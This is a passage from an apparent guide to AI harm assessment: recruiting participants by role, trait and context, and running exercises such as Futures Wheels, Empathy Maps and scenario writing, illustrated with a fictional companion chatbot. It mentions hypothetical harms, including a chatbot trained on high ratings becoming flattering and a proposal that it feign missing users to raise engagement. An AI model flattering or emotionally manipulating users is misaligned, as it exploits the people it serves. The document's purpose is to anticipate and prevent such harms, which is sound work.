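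*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models performed worse for users with less English or less formal education. The drop was greatest for users with both traits, and much smaller for well-educated users from outside the United States. A team that invited one fluent English speaker with little schooling and one foreign professor with limited English would therefore include each trait but miss the users most affected, who have both.

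A review cited in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025) found that 95% of 519 evaluations of language models for health were in English, so most evaluators wouldn't notice a problem that appears only in other languages. A team can run some checks without recruiting anyone. *MIRA* (2026) takes 60 low-risk medical questions and varies the language, English or Chinese, and how much the person seems to know about health. But invented questions differ from what people post online when they are worried.

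Advice that is safe for most people can be dangerous for someone with a particular health condition. Another incident in the database involved a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. Many websites give the general public the same advice, but the people contacting this service were among those it was most likely to hurt. Disability can also affect whether a safeguard works for someone. If Salieri's makers put a crisis number in an image without a text description, a blind user's screen reader won't read it out.

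Expertise doesn't always protect people. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old who had studied nutrition at college and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After reading on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, he ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and spent three weeks in hospital. Someone who knew less might never have tried this, and a chemist would probably have asked what the bromide was for. When Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, though he thought their answers omitted important things.

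*Dependence on the service* affects how much a user is harmed when it changes or stops. A casual user shut out of a companion app might switch to another, but the teenager on Reddit had relied on one to manage their mental health.

### Contexts that change the harm

The harm an error can cause depends on how people use the output. ShotSpotter estimates where a gunshot came from. When police use it to decide where to send a car, an error may waste a trip. In Chicago, prosecutors used its recordings in a murder case against an innocent man, who spent nearly a year in custody before they dropped the case for lack of evidence. A session with only patrol officers might not have considered how prosecutors would use the system.

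Supervision can catch a chatbot's errors before they cause harm. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six. The trial took place at one hospital, had no comparison group, and was funded by Google's parent company. Even if the results hold elsewhere, they apply to supervised use, and a patient using the chatbot alone at home would have nobody to correct it.

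Legal tools raise a similar issue. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) predicts that models which do well on questions prepared by lawyers will do worse for people representing themselves. As partial support, it cites general research in which typing and grammatical errors cut models' performance by roughly 20% to 33%. The paper doesn't measure this effect in legal advice, but a company could test for it cheaply by asking a few people without lawyers to type in their own problems.

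Time pressure limits a user's chance to correct a mistake. In Indiana, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a parked fire truck and hit it, killing a woman. A driver may have a second or two to notice such an error, while someone reading bad advice about a pension has time to think it over. A user who is calm in a workshop may not know how they would react under that pressure, so a team should also look for people who have experienced it.

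Unintended uses of an AI system can affect people its makers never considered. A caller in Canada used voice synthesis to imitate a couple's son and ask them for legal fees. The makers of the voice generator may have intended it for audiobooks. Their customers could have told them a lot about its pronunciation, but probably very little about the experience of receiving such a call.

### How harms vary by role in ECHO

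Tantalaki and colleagues designed ECHO to organise some of this variation. They tried it on medical diagnosis and hiring, asking people which harms a flaw in a system could cause, and to whom.

The researchers first gave GPT-4 an example list of stakeholders for a bank's loan system and asked for similar lists for two new systems, one that assesses patients and one that assesses job applicants. The hiring list included applicants' families, existing employees, regulators and trade unions. To keep the survey manageable, the researchers cut each list to four stakeholders: the patient or applicant, marginalised groups of patients or applicants, the developer, and the organisation using the system.

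The next step used *vignettes*, short fictional scenarios that each illustrate one of five biases. *Representation bias* means that the training data leave some people out. *Measurement bias* comes from using a poor substitute for what the system should measure. *Algorithmic bias* comes from choices in the model's design, such as making it too simple. *Evaluation bias* arises when developers test a system on the wrong people or in the wrong conditions, and *deployment bias* arises when someone uses it in a way its makers did not intend. In one vignette, developers test tooth-decay detection software only in urban clinics with advanced equipment, and the software then misses cavities on older X-ray machines elsewhere. Two domains, five biases and four roles gave 40 combinations.

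Students at two European universities, 251 in total, judged the harms. Most were aged 18 to 25, and most studied technical subjects. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two vignettes and chose up to two harms from a list for each vignette. GPT-4 also responded to all the vignettes, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'. No one took part as a recruiter or as a member of a hospital's staff or a product team.

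Finally, the researchers put the answers into an *ethical matrix* for each domain, with a row for each role and a column for each bias. Each cell shows the harms that at least half the respondents chose or, if none reached half, the most popular ones. The table below shows the column for evaluation bias in both domains.

| Role | Diagnosis | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Person assessed | Worse health or wellbeing (56%), lost opportunity (56%), lost service or benefit (50%) | Lost opportunity (72%) |
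| Marginalised groups | Alienation (44%) | Reduction to fixed categories (56%), demeaning treatment (50%) |
| Developer | Extra work (53%) | Extra work (47%) |
| Organisation | Worse health or wellbeing (61%) | Lost opportunity (61%) |

Respondents associated the same kind of flaw with illness in one domain and lost jobs in the other, and with extra work for developers in both. They associated other kinds of problems with different harms. For example, when a company used a hiring system outside its intended role, 56% of respondents thought the developer would suffer a loss of control. A team that discussed evaluation bias only in general terms could miss most of these differences.

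Some of the differences come from the study's design, because respondents chose harms to marginalised groups from a separate list. The statistical tests compared the five biases within each role and domain, but did not compare roles or domains with each other. Only one of the eight tests, for marginalised patient groups, gave a clear result (p = 0.001). Four more passed a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Each vignette had only about 16 responses, and the researchers did not correct for running many tests.

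The students' lack of experience in the roles matters even more. Respondents said a biased diagnostic system would damage the hospital's health and wellbeing, which Tantalaki and colleagues interpret as harm to its reputation. A hospital manager might have mentioned lawsuits or nurses losing trust in the software. ECHO gives a team good questions to ask, but the students' answers are weaker evidence of what people in those jobs would say.

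### People who never use the system

ECHO's shortened list dropped applicants' families, who may depend on a salary without seeing the software that helped decide who got the job. Affected non-users like these are common in reports of harm. Richards and colleagues sorted 962 incidents by who was harmed. Members of the public appeared in 39%, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%. The categories overlap because one incident can harm several groups and one person can belong to more than one.

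The researchers used "the public" to mean people harmed during ordinary activities they can't avoid, such as walking down the street or going to a hospital. They used "vulnerable" to mean people harmed because of a trait such as age, poverty or a legally protected characteristic. A pupil harmed at school could belong to both groups.

Users were not among the recorded victims in about 65% of incidents. Some of the victims were employees, who had their own category and may have worked with the system. But many had not chosen to have any contact with it. In a Spanish town, someone used an AI app to make fake nude images of schoolgirls. A session with the app's users would have included the people most likely to cause the harm, but possibly none of the victims. De Miguel Velazquez's figure of 69% doesn't contradict this, because it describes where harms arise, not who suffers them.

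The percentages describe only the incidents in the database. Richards and colleagues point out that the database depends on news reports, nearly all in English, and that a few people submitted many of them. Journalists prefer surprising events, so the database is more likely to include a deepfake scandal than a thousand people slowly becoming lonelier. How often users are harmed also depends on who runs the product. When a large technology company had both built and deployed the system, users were among those harmed in 76% of incidents. Salieri's makers would have good reason to invite mostly users, as long as they also invite some of those users' classmates, parents and partners.

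### A recruitment grid

To plan recruitment, a team can list the roles, including people who use the system, people who use it on someone else's behalf and people who don't use it at all. It can then combine the roles with user characteristics and contexts of use, mark the combinations where a failure could do serious harm, and recruit people for those. Five roles, six characteristics and four contexts make 120 combinations, so most will have to go without participants. Kempermann and colleagues similarly recommend giving priority to highly vulnerable users in high-stakes situations, since nobody can evaluate every combination.

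For Salieri, the marked cells might include these:

| Role | Characteristic | Context | Possible harm | Whom to invite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Teenager with few friends | Alone at night, in distress | Bad advice that no adult notices | Young people who have used companions, and a youth counsellor |
| User | Relies on it every day | An outage or sudden update | Panic or grief | People who have been through one |
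| User | Limited English, no regular doctor | Asks about a medicine | A wrong dose that nobody checks | Patients from a community clinic, with an interpreter |
| Care worker | Little technical training | Uses Salieri to keep residents with dementia company | Confusion, or fewer human visits | Care workers, residents who can take part, and relatives |
| Non-user | Classmate of a user | The user uploads private messages | Loss of privacy without consent | Pupils who don't use companions |

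If Salieri's engineers mark the grid's cells by themselves, they will mark the harms they can already imagine, which are the ones they least need help with. The team can add some cells by reading incident reports and by asking each participant who else to talk to. It also makes sense to keep a few places for people chosen at random, in case nobody thought of the important trait.

Some cells in the grid are hard to fill responsibly. For example, a team shouldn't put a fifteen-year-old in crisis in a workshop just to complete the grid. It could instead interview an adult who used an AI companion through a similar period, and ask counsellors what they see now. Neither gives quite the same information as the teenager would, so the team should record the cell as only partly covered.

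### How many people a random group misses

A company might prefer to invite six users at random, which seems fair and takes less work. If a share *p* of users have some trait, each person chosen at random lacks it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* people in a group lack it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them has the trait is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 10% of users have a trait, a random group of six has a 47% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take 29 people, which is too many for one conversation.

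| Share of users with the trait | Group of 6 | Group of 12 | 30 people over five sessions | People needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 26% | 299 |

The bottom row matters most because harm is often worst for people with a combination of traits. If two traits each occur in 10% of users and are independent, only 1% of users have both, and a random group of six has about a 6% chance of including such a person. The group has about a 22% chance of including both traits, but they may belong to different people, as with the fluent speaker and the foreign professor.

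In practice, traits are often linked, which changes the numbers. If 10% of people have poor health and half of them also have little money, then 5% have both, and a random group of six has a 26% chance of including at least one such person. That chance is still too low to rely on if the harm is serious.

Teams therefore use *purposive recruitment*, choosing people because they have a relevant trait or experience. Three people who have lived through a companion's personality change can fill a cell that dozens of random users might leave empty. A team that screens users at random would need to contact about 100 on average to find one with a combination of traits shared by 1% of users, so recruiting through a clinic, school or support group that already knows such people is usually easier.

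Several sessions are also better than one large one. Thirty people can't all talk in two hours, some need an interpreter, and a teenager may not describe their nights with Salieri in front of other people's parents. Separate sessions also let a team use what it learns in earlier sessions to decide whom to invite to later ones.

A group chosen this way no longer resembles the user population, so the team can't use it to judge how common a harm is. If four of six participants panicked during an outage, the team has learned that the harm happens and what it is like, but it needs usage data or a survey to estimate how often.

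### Can one person speak for a group?

One participant can't speak for all blind people or all teenagers just because they are blind or seventeen. If a company writes "older users are comfortable with this" because one retired teacher said so, it would have been better off not consulting her, because the record now suggests that someone checked what older users in general think.

Relying on one person to represent a group is a bigger problem for some conclusions than for others. One person is enough to show that a harm is possible. If a user says that Salieri's cheerful messages reached her on the day of her husband's funeral, the team can add that harm to its list without knowing how other widows feel. But one person reporting no problem is weak evidence that others have none, and one person's view of which harms matter most doesn't show what others think. A facilitator can help by asking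 a participant what happened to her instead of what people like her want.

Inviting at least two people who share an important trait also helps, because they can disagree with each other. Random recruitment rarely achieves this. If 10% of users have a trait, a random group of six will include two or more people with it only about 11% of the time.

It also matters which group a participant is supposed to represent. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), written after a workshop Dai ran at UC Berkeley on public feedback about AI, discusses three candidates, each of which gives a different picture: users, paid participants in studies and polls, and anyone who chooses to report a problem. Dai's own research used Reddit posts to learn about ChatGPT's users, but she calls that "a very particular choice" of public. Polls presented at the workshop showed that users of Claude, like AI experts, were generally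 positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. This difference is another reason for Salieri's makers not to recruit only from their customer list.

With paid participants, the drawback is that low pay may affect who signs up. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that workshop participants were unsure what effect this has. Several of the experiments above used paid participants. Kopka and colleagues paid €0.53 for about four minutes, or roughly €8 an hour before a small bonus. A single parent with two jobs might know a lot about using a chatbot instead of a doctor but have no time to take part at that rate. Higher pay, childcare and evening sessions would probably do more to recruit people in that position than a more sophisticated sampling method.

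A participant whom the company picked has no authority to speak for other users. They can't replace her, and she may never have asked them what they think. That is acceptable if the aim is to learn about harms. If the company wants to claim that a group agreed to something, it needs people whom the group chose, such as officers of a patients' association. These representatives may have less recent experience of the product, so a company that wants both knowledge and consent may have to invite both kinds of participant.

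## Exercises for imagining failures

When Li and colleagues asked people what could go wrong with a chatbot, they most often mentioned invented facts and other poor answers. Even a team that recruits carefully may hear little else if it opens with that question. Exercises give people something narrower to think about, such as one decision by a developer or one person's evening. Govers and colleagues also chose structured exercises because in open brainstorming people have to wait to speak and may hold ideas back for fear of criticism.

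### Describing the system to non-engineers

Before the exercises start, someone has to explain Salieri to the people who will use it. The description "a chatbot that keeps you company" has too little detail for them to find a flaw, and they may learn nothing from an engineer's design document.

In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this problem inside companies. Engineers make early choices, such as about training data, and designers and product managers then have to judge what those choices could do to people. Wu and colleagues use the term *knowledge handoff* for passing on the understanding needed to do this. They interviewed four AI developers, two product managers and two designers. All eight thought someone technical should start the plan, to make sure it was feasible. One said, "My PM often overestimates what the model can achieve." But three acknowledged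 that it was hard to translate technical specifications into choices that non-engineers could evaluate. Their usual software, such as Google Docs and the project tracker Jira, did little to help.

AI LEGO is a web tool in which a developer describes a planned system as a set of linked blocks. Each block covers one of eight stages of development, such as defining the problem, building the dataset or collecting feedback. The developer fills in each block by answering a prompt, such as where the training data come from. A designer or product manager then opens the block and writes down any problems in response to a matching question, such as whether the data raise concerns about bias or privacy. In the full version, they can also have GPT-4 play someone the system might affect.

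One of Salieri's blocks might read, "We train Salieri on conversations that users rated highly." Most people can follow that sentence, and a user might reply that she gives top ratings when a chatbot takes her side against her sister. The team then has a reason to expect flattery from Salieri before training it.

To test AI LEGO, Wu and colleagues put 18 practitioners into six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer who didn't know one another. Each developer wrote plans for three systems based on real AI incidents. The manager and designer then reviewed the plans separately, spending about 15 minutes on each. For one plan they used Google Docs with a table for recording harms, for another they used a lite version of AI LEGO without the simulated people, and for the third they used the full version.

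Reviewers found an average of 5.6 problematic design choices with the full version and 1.9 with Google Docs. Two of the researchers rated every harm without knowing which tool the reviewer had used. They tended to rate the harms found with the full version as more likely to occur, although the median rating was 3 out of 4 for both tools. Their severity ratings did not differ significantly between the tools, but the two had often disagreed about severity before discussing their ratings (kappa 0.30), so they could easily have missed a difference.

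Wu and colleagues report that only the full version clearly increased the number of harms identified, and eight of the 12 reviewers mainly credited the simulated people. These results therefore don't show that the plain-language plan was enough on its own, though seven reviewers said the stages helped them organise their thoughts. No end-users took part, and the team members never met because each worked alone with a researcher.

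Some of AI LEGO's review questions would need rewriting for end-users. A sixteen-year-old can't judge whether an algorithm suits its task, so she could instead be asked what Salieri would have to get wrong to hurt her. Participants may hardly discuss design choices if they have no plan to read. *Investigating accountability for Artificial Intelligence through risk governance* describes a workshop whose participants mostly named risks to society, end-users and organisations, and said less about design decisions, accuracy and security. The researchers thought that participants' backgrounds or the event's connection with AI ethics might explain this.

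The way a system is described can also affect which harms people imagine. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, warn that biased instructions can lead participants to produce an equally biased set of impacts. If Salieri's makers present its memory as a way to feel understood, users may not think to ask who else can read it.

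Trying a system gives people something to compare with the makers' description. Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025), in *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, had each group use generative AI to make a greeting card about its city before discussing the technology. A greeting card takes only a few minutes, but Salieri's users might need to try a prototype for a week or more, because they can't find out how it feels to be forgotten by Salieri until it has had time to learn something about them.

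### The Futures Wheel

In a *Futures Wheel*, a group starts with one change and works outwards through its consequences. In Govers and colleagues' version, the group assumes that the AI system has become mainstream. It asks what would happen next and places the direct consequences that everyone agrees are plausible in a ring around the centre. It then asks the same question about each consequence in that ring, and again about those in the second ring, to make three rings. Participants mark each consequence as a benefit, a risk or neutral, group related ones and propose mitigations for the risks.

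Hohendanner and colleagues used a four-ring version in workshops with laypeople in July and August 2024, with 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. The workshops lasted either six or three and a half hours. Participants heard short talks about AI, then split into groups of four to seven, each with a facilitator who had two hours of training. Each group read summaries of good and bad local news about AI and chose education, public services or the arts as its topic. The education groups asked what would happen if personal AI learning companions became standard. They wrote consequences on sticky notes, added consequences of those consequences, and voted on which to discuss further.

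Suppose a developer and a user make a three-ring wheel for Salieri. In the centre they write, "Talking to an AI companion every day is normal." Part of their wheel might look like this:

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer:** To afford so many users, the company switches to a cheaper model at busy times. | **User:** Salieri gets curt in the evenings, and I think I've upset it. | **User:** I apologise to it and stop telling it about anything difficult. |
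| **User:** People message Salieri at night instead of a friend. | **User:** Their friends stop expecting to hear from them. | **Developer:** An outage cuts everyone off at once, and many of them have nobody else to message. |
| **User:** Shy people practise conversations with it. | **User:** Some make friends and use Salieri less. | **Developer:** Usage falls, and someone proposes that Salieri should say it misses them. |
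| **Developer:** Salieri stores what users say about other people. | **User:** It knows about my sister's divorce, and she has never used it. | **Developer:** Her husband's lawyer asks the company for the conversations. |

Neither the user nor the developer would have been likely to complete the top row alone. The user doesn't know that the company may switch models, and the developer thinks of switching as a way to save money. Once they share what they know, the mitigation is fairly obvious. The company can tell users when it changes the model, or keep the same model for a whole conversation.

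The row about shy people starts with a benefit and ends with a harm. A team that started by listing benefits and harms separately might praise Salieri for helping people make friends without noticing that the company loses money when Salieri succeeds. That loss would give the company a reason to break any early promise that Salieri won't act hurt when someone logs off.

A futures wheel grows quickly. If the starting event and every consequence each lead to three more consequences, the first three rings contain 3, 9 and 27 notes, or 39 in all. A fourth ring adds 81. At one minute per note, three rings take 39 minutes and four take two hours, so most groups will have to follow only a few branches.

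A chain can also sound more likely than it is. Suppose the group gives each step a 60% chance of happening if the previous one does. The consequence in the third ring then has only about a 22% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) of happening by that route. Other routes may lead to the same consequence, so its total probability may be higher, but the low figure is a good reason not to treat a vivid final note as a forecast.

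Requiring everyone to agree that a consequence is plausible keeps out wild guesses, but it also lets one sceptical engineer block a harm that a user has experienced. The group could keep disputed notes and write the objection beside them. A wheel that assumes Salieri is popular also won't easily lead the group to consider the company going bankrupt and users losing their companion overnight. The team could make a smaller wheel with "Salieri shuts down" in the centre.

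There is limited evidence that people find more harms with the wheel than in an ordinary discussion. The Global AI Dialogues showed that laypeople can use the method, but had no comparison group to measure how much it adds. Govers and colleagues' workshops included a free-form control but mainly tested AI assistance. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to simulate the exercise. Commercial risk-assessment software includes the wheel, but that is only evidence that companies like it.

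### Empathy Mapping

In *Empathy Mapping*, a group writes down what one person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues asked each team to map two people with a stake in the AI system, one the team could relate to and one it couldn't. Teams chose from a set of characters of different ages, genders, jobs and backgrounds, or invented their own.

Salieri's team might map the father of a boy who uses it every night. He *sees* a light under the bedroom door. He *hears* his son laughing and, an hour later, crying. He *says* it's time to sleep. He *thinks* his son may have a girlfriend. He *feels* shut out. What he *does* is look for a parental setting, but he finds that he can either read every conversation or learn nothing. The map turns a general worry about teenagers into a design problem. The team might solve it with an alert that tells a parent their child may be in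 danger without showing what the child wrote.

If nobody on the team has been in that position, the map may contain only what they already believed about fathers. The students in ECHO had the same difficulty when they guessed how a biased diagnostic system would harm a hospital. The risk is probably greatest with the person the team can't relate to, who is also the one it most needs to understand. If a real father attends, the team can fill in the map first and then ask him to correct it. His corrections would show the team what it had misunderstood about him, which it wouldn't learn if he filled in the map himself.

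An Empathy Map also describes a single moment. On the first evening, the father may feel relieved that his son has someone to talk to. Six months later, he may notice that the boy's friends no longer visit. Making a map for each date is a simple way to look for harms that build up slowly.

A company could easily have a real user correct its product team's map. This would be a new variation on Govers and colleagues' workshops, which didn't bring a product team together with its users.

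### Invented reviews and failure cards

Some exercises use cards to start a conversation. In *Judgment Call*, a game that Govers and colleagues describe, players use invented user reviews to explore why people might like or dislike an AI product. One user might give Salieri five stars because it remembered her dog's name after six months, while another might give it one star because it asked about his dog the week after the dog died. Both reviews are about Salieri's memory, so improving that alone won't fix the complaint. The developers need to decide how Salieri would know about a death and how it should respond.

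People already know how to write a review, so the game needs little explanation. But reviewers mostly write about things they have noticed, and they don't notice most decisions about data. Customer reviews also leave out people who aren't customers, such as the sister whose divorce Salieri remembers. Players could fill these gaps by writing some reviews as non-users, or as customers who have just read about a data leak. Govers and colleagues say the game helps teams identify risks and benefits but doesn't cover the full range of impacts and mitigations that an impact assessment needs.

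A *failure card* describes a way AI systems go wrong, and the group considers whether theirs could do the same. Hohendanner and colleagues used similar "risk impulse cards" in the Global AI Dialogues. The cards covered four categories of risk from academic research, with critical questions and short examples from existing AI systems. Facilitators handed them out only when a group seemed to be running out of ideas for its wheel. The researchers wanted the cards to balance any overly optimistic claims about AI that participants had heard.

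Waiting lets participants record their own worries before the organisers suggest any. For Salieri, a card might describe a chatbot character whose personality changed overnight when the company updated it. A user who has been through this could talk about it, and a developer could say how often Salieri's model is likely to change.

Li and colleagues' survey offers some indirect support for cards, since reading about a data failure led people to think of different harms. But the Global AI Dialogues didn't test what the risk cards added, and cards can make harms look more important than participants think they are. If a group mentions privacy right after reading a card about privacy, the team shouldn't report that users raised it unprompted. A facilitator can avoid this by marking which notes people wrote after seeing the cards.

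### Reading stories before listing harms

A short story can show how a failure affects a person. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write five-sentence stories about health products. In one, an AI system rates a construction worker as high-risk for diabetes because he takes few steps and has a high resting heart rate. He explains that his job is physically demanding, but the doctor trusts the system and orders unnecessary tests. A card labelled "inaccurate risk score" would have left out that the doctor dismissed the information she needed to catch the mistake.

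Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 45 people to three conditions. Everyone took a tutorial and then filled in part of a *model card*, a document describing an AI system's intended uses, benefits and risks. They had to list at least two good and two bad uses. The control group started the card straight after the tutorial. A second group first read one hopeful and one harmful story about a system, such as a monitor that listens continuously to older adults with dementia. A third group explored the stories in a discussion with a moderator and two experts, all played by a language model.

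The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types. In the control group, reduced health or well-being made up 32.3% of answers, loss of a service or benefit 24.2%, and privacy violations 22.6%. Together these three types account for 79.1%, a figure the paper's abstract attributes to privacy and well-being alone. Answers from people who read stories were spread more evenly across the types. Cultural harms, political and civic harms, and violence that technology makes easier appeared only among those who also took part in the discussion.

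Zhao and colleagues measured the spread with *Shannon entropy*:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that fall into harm type *i*. H is 0 if every answer is of the same type and about 4.09 if answers are spread evenly over all 17. It was 2.33 for the control group, 2.93 for people who only read the stories and 3.70 for those who also had the discussion. The answers were as varied as if people had divided them equally among 2 to the power of H types, which is about five, eight and 13 types, respectively.

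A wider spread of harms doesn't necessarily make a better list, though. One person in the discussion group mentioned sexual deepfake videos made without consent, but none of the three products in the study makes videos. Such an answer increases entropy, but the developer learns nothing about the product from it. The two people who sorted the answers also agreed only moderately on which type each harm belonged to (kappa 0.44).

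People in the story conditions also had more time and preparation. Their tutorial included five extra slides about using stories to think about harm. Sessions lasted 30 to 45 minutes for the control group, 40 to 50 for readers and 45 to 55 for those who had the discussion. Participants were mostly students and professionals in technical fields who had an interest in AI ethics or had studied it. No group consisted of patients or clinicians, so the study can't show whether stories would help a patient and a developer work together.

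The kind of story may matter. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports an experiment in which practitioners looked for harms twice, first without stories and then with either ordinary stories or ones the researchers called "sticky". Those who read sticky stories spent much longer on the second task and found harms in more distinct categories. The stories also helped some participants who had been stuck on one category. The extra time may explain part of the improvement, but participants spent it because the stories had engaged them. That engagement is useful in itself to a company whose engineers would otherwise stop after two minutes.

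A story prepared for Salieri could be about a user who wakes to find the site down. Organisers should probably read the group more than one story, or participants may spend the session thinking of what else could happen during an outage.

### Writing scenarios

Participants can also write the stories themselves. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues) describes scenario building as an established way to anticipate the future of emerging technologies. *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) argues that risk assessments should use scenario building to look beyond checklists and known harms, and provides a guidebook for doing so. The stories are "sociotechnical" because they cover how people and technology affect each other, not just whether the technology works.

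Kieslich and colleagues described a story-writing exercise in their 2024 paper. Organisers explain what the technology can do, where it falls short and how it is developing, and tell participants what makes a good story. Working alone, each participant writes a story about how the technology might affect people in the future, then explains which of their values it reflects and suggests mitigations or judges existing ones. Organisers look for common themes and previously unidentified impacts in the stories. They can recruit developers and companies using the technology as well as end-users, and run the exercise as a survey or a workshop.

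In an earlier survey, *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked US residents to write a story about personal chatbots, with a setting, characters and a plot. The story had to be at least 1,000 characters long, and the whole survey took about 45 minutes on average. Participants earned $9.75, plus another $2 if their story was among the best tenth. The researchers told them not to use AI and blocked pasting. Even so, 14 of the 135 people recruited withdrew after the researchers asked them about signs that AI had written their stories. The researchers excluded another 15 stories that were not about personal chatbots, which left 106.

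Of these stories, 47 described good effects on individuals and 40 described bad ones. Only five described benefits for society, while 26 described harms. Some stories described more than one kind of effect. Some characters gained confidence, got advice on social situations or found someone to listen to them. Others became dependent on chatbots, saw less of other people or lost control of private information. One writer imagined isolation becoming so common that the birth rate fell, and another thought people would give up religion.

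A story can show how several effects combine in a person's life. A lonely man might gain enough confidence from Salieri to apply for a job. He gets it, tells Salieri about his new colleagues, and then learns that his employer can read those conversations. A list with "more confidence" and "loss of privacy" on it would not show that he had new colleagues to talk about because Salieri had helped him get the job.

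People's own stories can be hard to analyse because, as Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues had found, they often combine several harms. For *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), they wanted laypeople to respond to one harm at a time, so they gave them scenarios written by GPT-4. That makes sense for a survey about particular mitigations, but a team still looking for harms would miss the combinations it wants to find.

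Scenario writing takes time and money because someone has to pay the writers and read their work. It also suits people who are comfortable writing. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that some marginalised groups may be unable or unwilling to take part. Salieri's makers could let people record a story or tell it to an interviewer instead of writing it.

*My Future with My Chatbot* surveyed members of the public rather than bringing together the users and developers of a particular product. SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026) describes a scenario workshop in Berlin for 17 people from different professions and generations, though its subject was society, not one product. In a joint session, a developer and a user could write separate stories about the same feature and swap them. The developer could mark anything Salieri couldn't do, and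 the user could mark anything a person wouldn't do. For example, a user who has lost a companion to an update would object if the developer's hero calmly read a notice about the new model and carried on chatting.

### Choosing an exercise

A team that has only two hours and knows little about its users' lives could spend most of that time on scenarios or Empathy Maps. If the team understands one user's situation well but hasn't thought about what happens when millions of people use the product, a Futures Wheel would be a better choice. Either way, the team needs a plain description of the system, and it can save the cards for when people run out of ideas.

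None of the studies described here tested these exercises with a product's developers and its users in the same session. The times marked "est." in the table are rough estimates for planning, and the others come from the studies.

| Exercise | Time | Expertise needed | Harms it favours | Tried with practitioners and users together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language plan, as in AI LEGO | About 15 minutes to write and 15 to review | A developer who can explain the design | Harms from data, model and testing choices | No. Practitioners worked in separate sessions |
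| Futures Wheel | 45 to 90 minutes (est.), or part of a workshop of 3.5 to 6 hours | A facilitator | Indirect harms and harms to society | No. Laypeople used it in one project, and employees, researchers and students in another |
| Empathy Mapping | 20 to 30 minutes per person mapped (est.) | Someone who knows that person's life | Emotional and everyday harms | No. Employees, researchers and students used it |
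| Judgment Call | About an hour (est.) | Basic knowledge of the product | Harms that customers notice | Teams have used it, but evidence from joint sessions is lacking |
| Failure cards | 10 to 15 minutes (est.) | Someone to choose the failures | Known failures that participants might not mention | No. Laypeople used similar cards |
| Reading stories | 40 to 55 minutes, including a tutorial | Someone to write or check the stories | A wide range, including some unrelated to the product | No. Most readers had technical backgrounds |
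| Scenario writing | About 45 minutes, plus analysis | Confidence in writing, and someone to analyse the stories | Personal harms and combinations of harms | Its designers intend it for both groups, but the chatbot survey used only the public |

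## What a joint session adds and what it costs

Suppose a woman trying out Salieri deletes her messages every morning because they embarrass her. She sees nothing wrong with this, so she wouldn't mention it if asked to list harms. One of Salieri's engineers has built a safeguard that suggests a helpline if it finds enough signs of distress in a user's last 50 messages. He assumes that people keep their messages, so he wouldn't list deleted messages as a risk either. But if she mentions her habit while he is in the room, he may realise that the safeguard starts over every day. Someone like her could get worse for weeks without ever seeing the helpline number.

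A joint session should be good at finding harms like this, because each person has half the information needed to notice them. Separate sessions could find them too, if someone passed the right information between them. But a researcher who asked this user about harms would have no reason to write down when she deletes her messages. All seven industry developers interviewed for *WeAudit* (2025) used crowdsourcing platforms to have people outside their teams look for faults in their AI products. An engineer can read the resulting complaints but can't easily ask the people who wrote them about habits they didn't mention.

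Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user has a 50% chance of mentioning her habit to a researcher, the researcher has a 50% chance of passing it on, and the engineer then has a 60% chance of seeing the problem. Separate sessions would find the harm 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6). A joint session doesn't depend on the researcher passing the habit on, so it would find the harm 30% of the time if the user is just as likely to speak. If the engineers' presence cuts her chance of mentioning the habit to 20%, the joint session would find the harm only 12% of the time. The choice between joint and separate sessions therefore depends heavily on how much people hold back when others are in the room, which psychologists have studied for decades.

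### Waiting to speak

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that "the average person can think up twice as many ideas" in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared groups with the same number of people working separately. The researchers pooled the separate workers' ideas and counted duplicates only once. In 18 experiments, the people working alone produced more ideas. The other four, which all used pairs, found no difference.

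Diehl and Stroebe ran four more experiments to find out why. In the last one, 60 psychology students had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. They worked in sets of four. Some sat together and talked, and some worked alone. The rest sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when one of the four was speaking. Some of them had to wait until nobody else's light was on before speaking, and others could ignore the lights.

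| Condition | Had to wait to speak? | Heard the others? | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group | Yes | Yes | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.67 |
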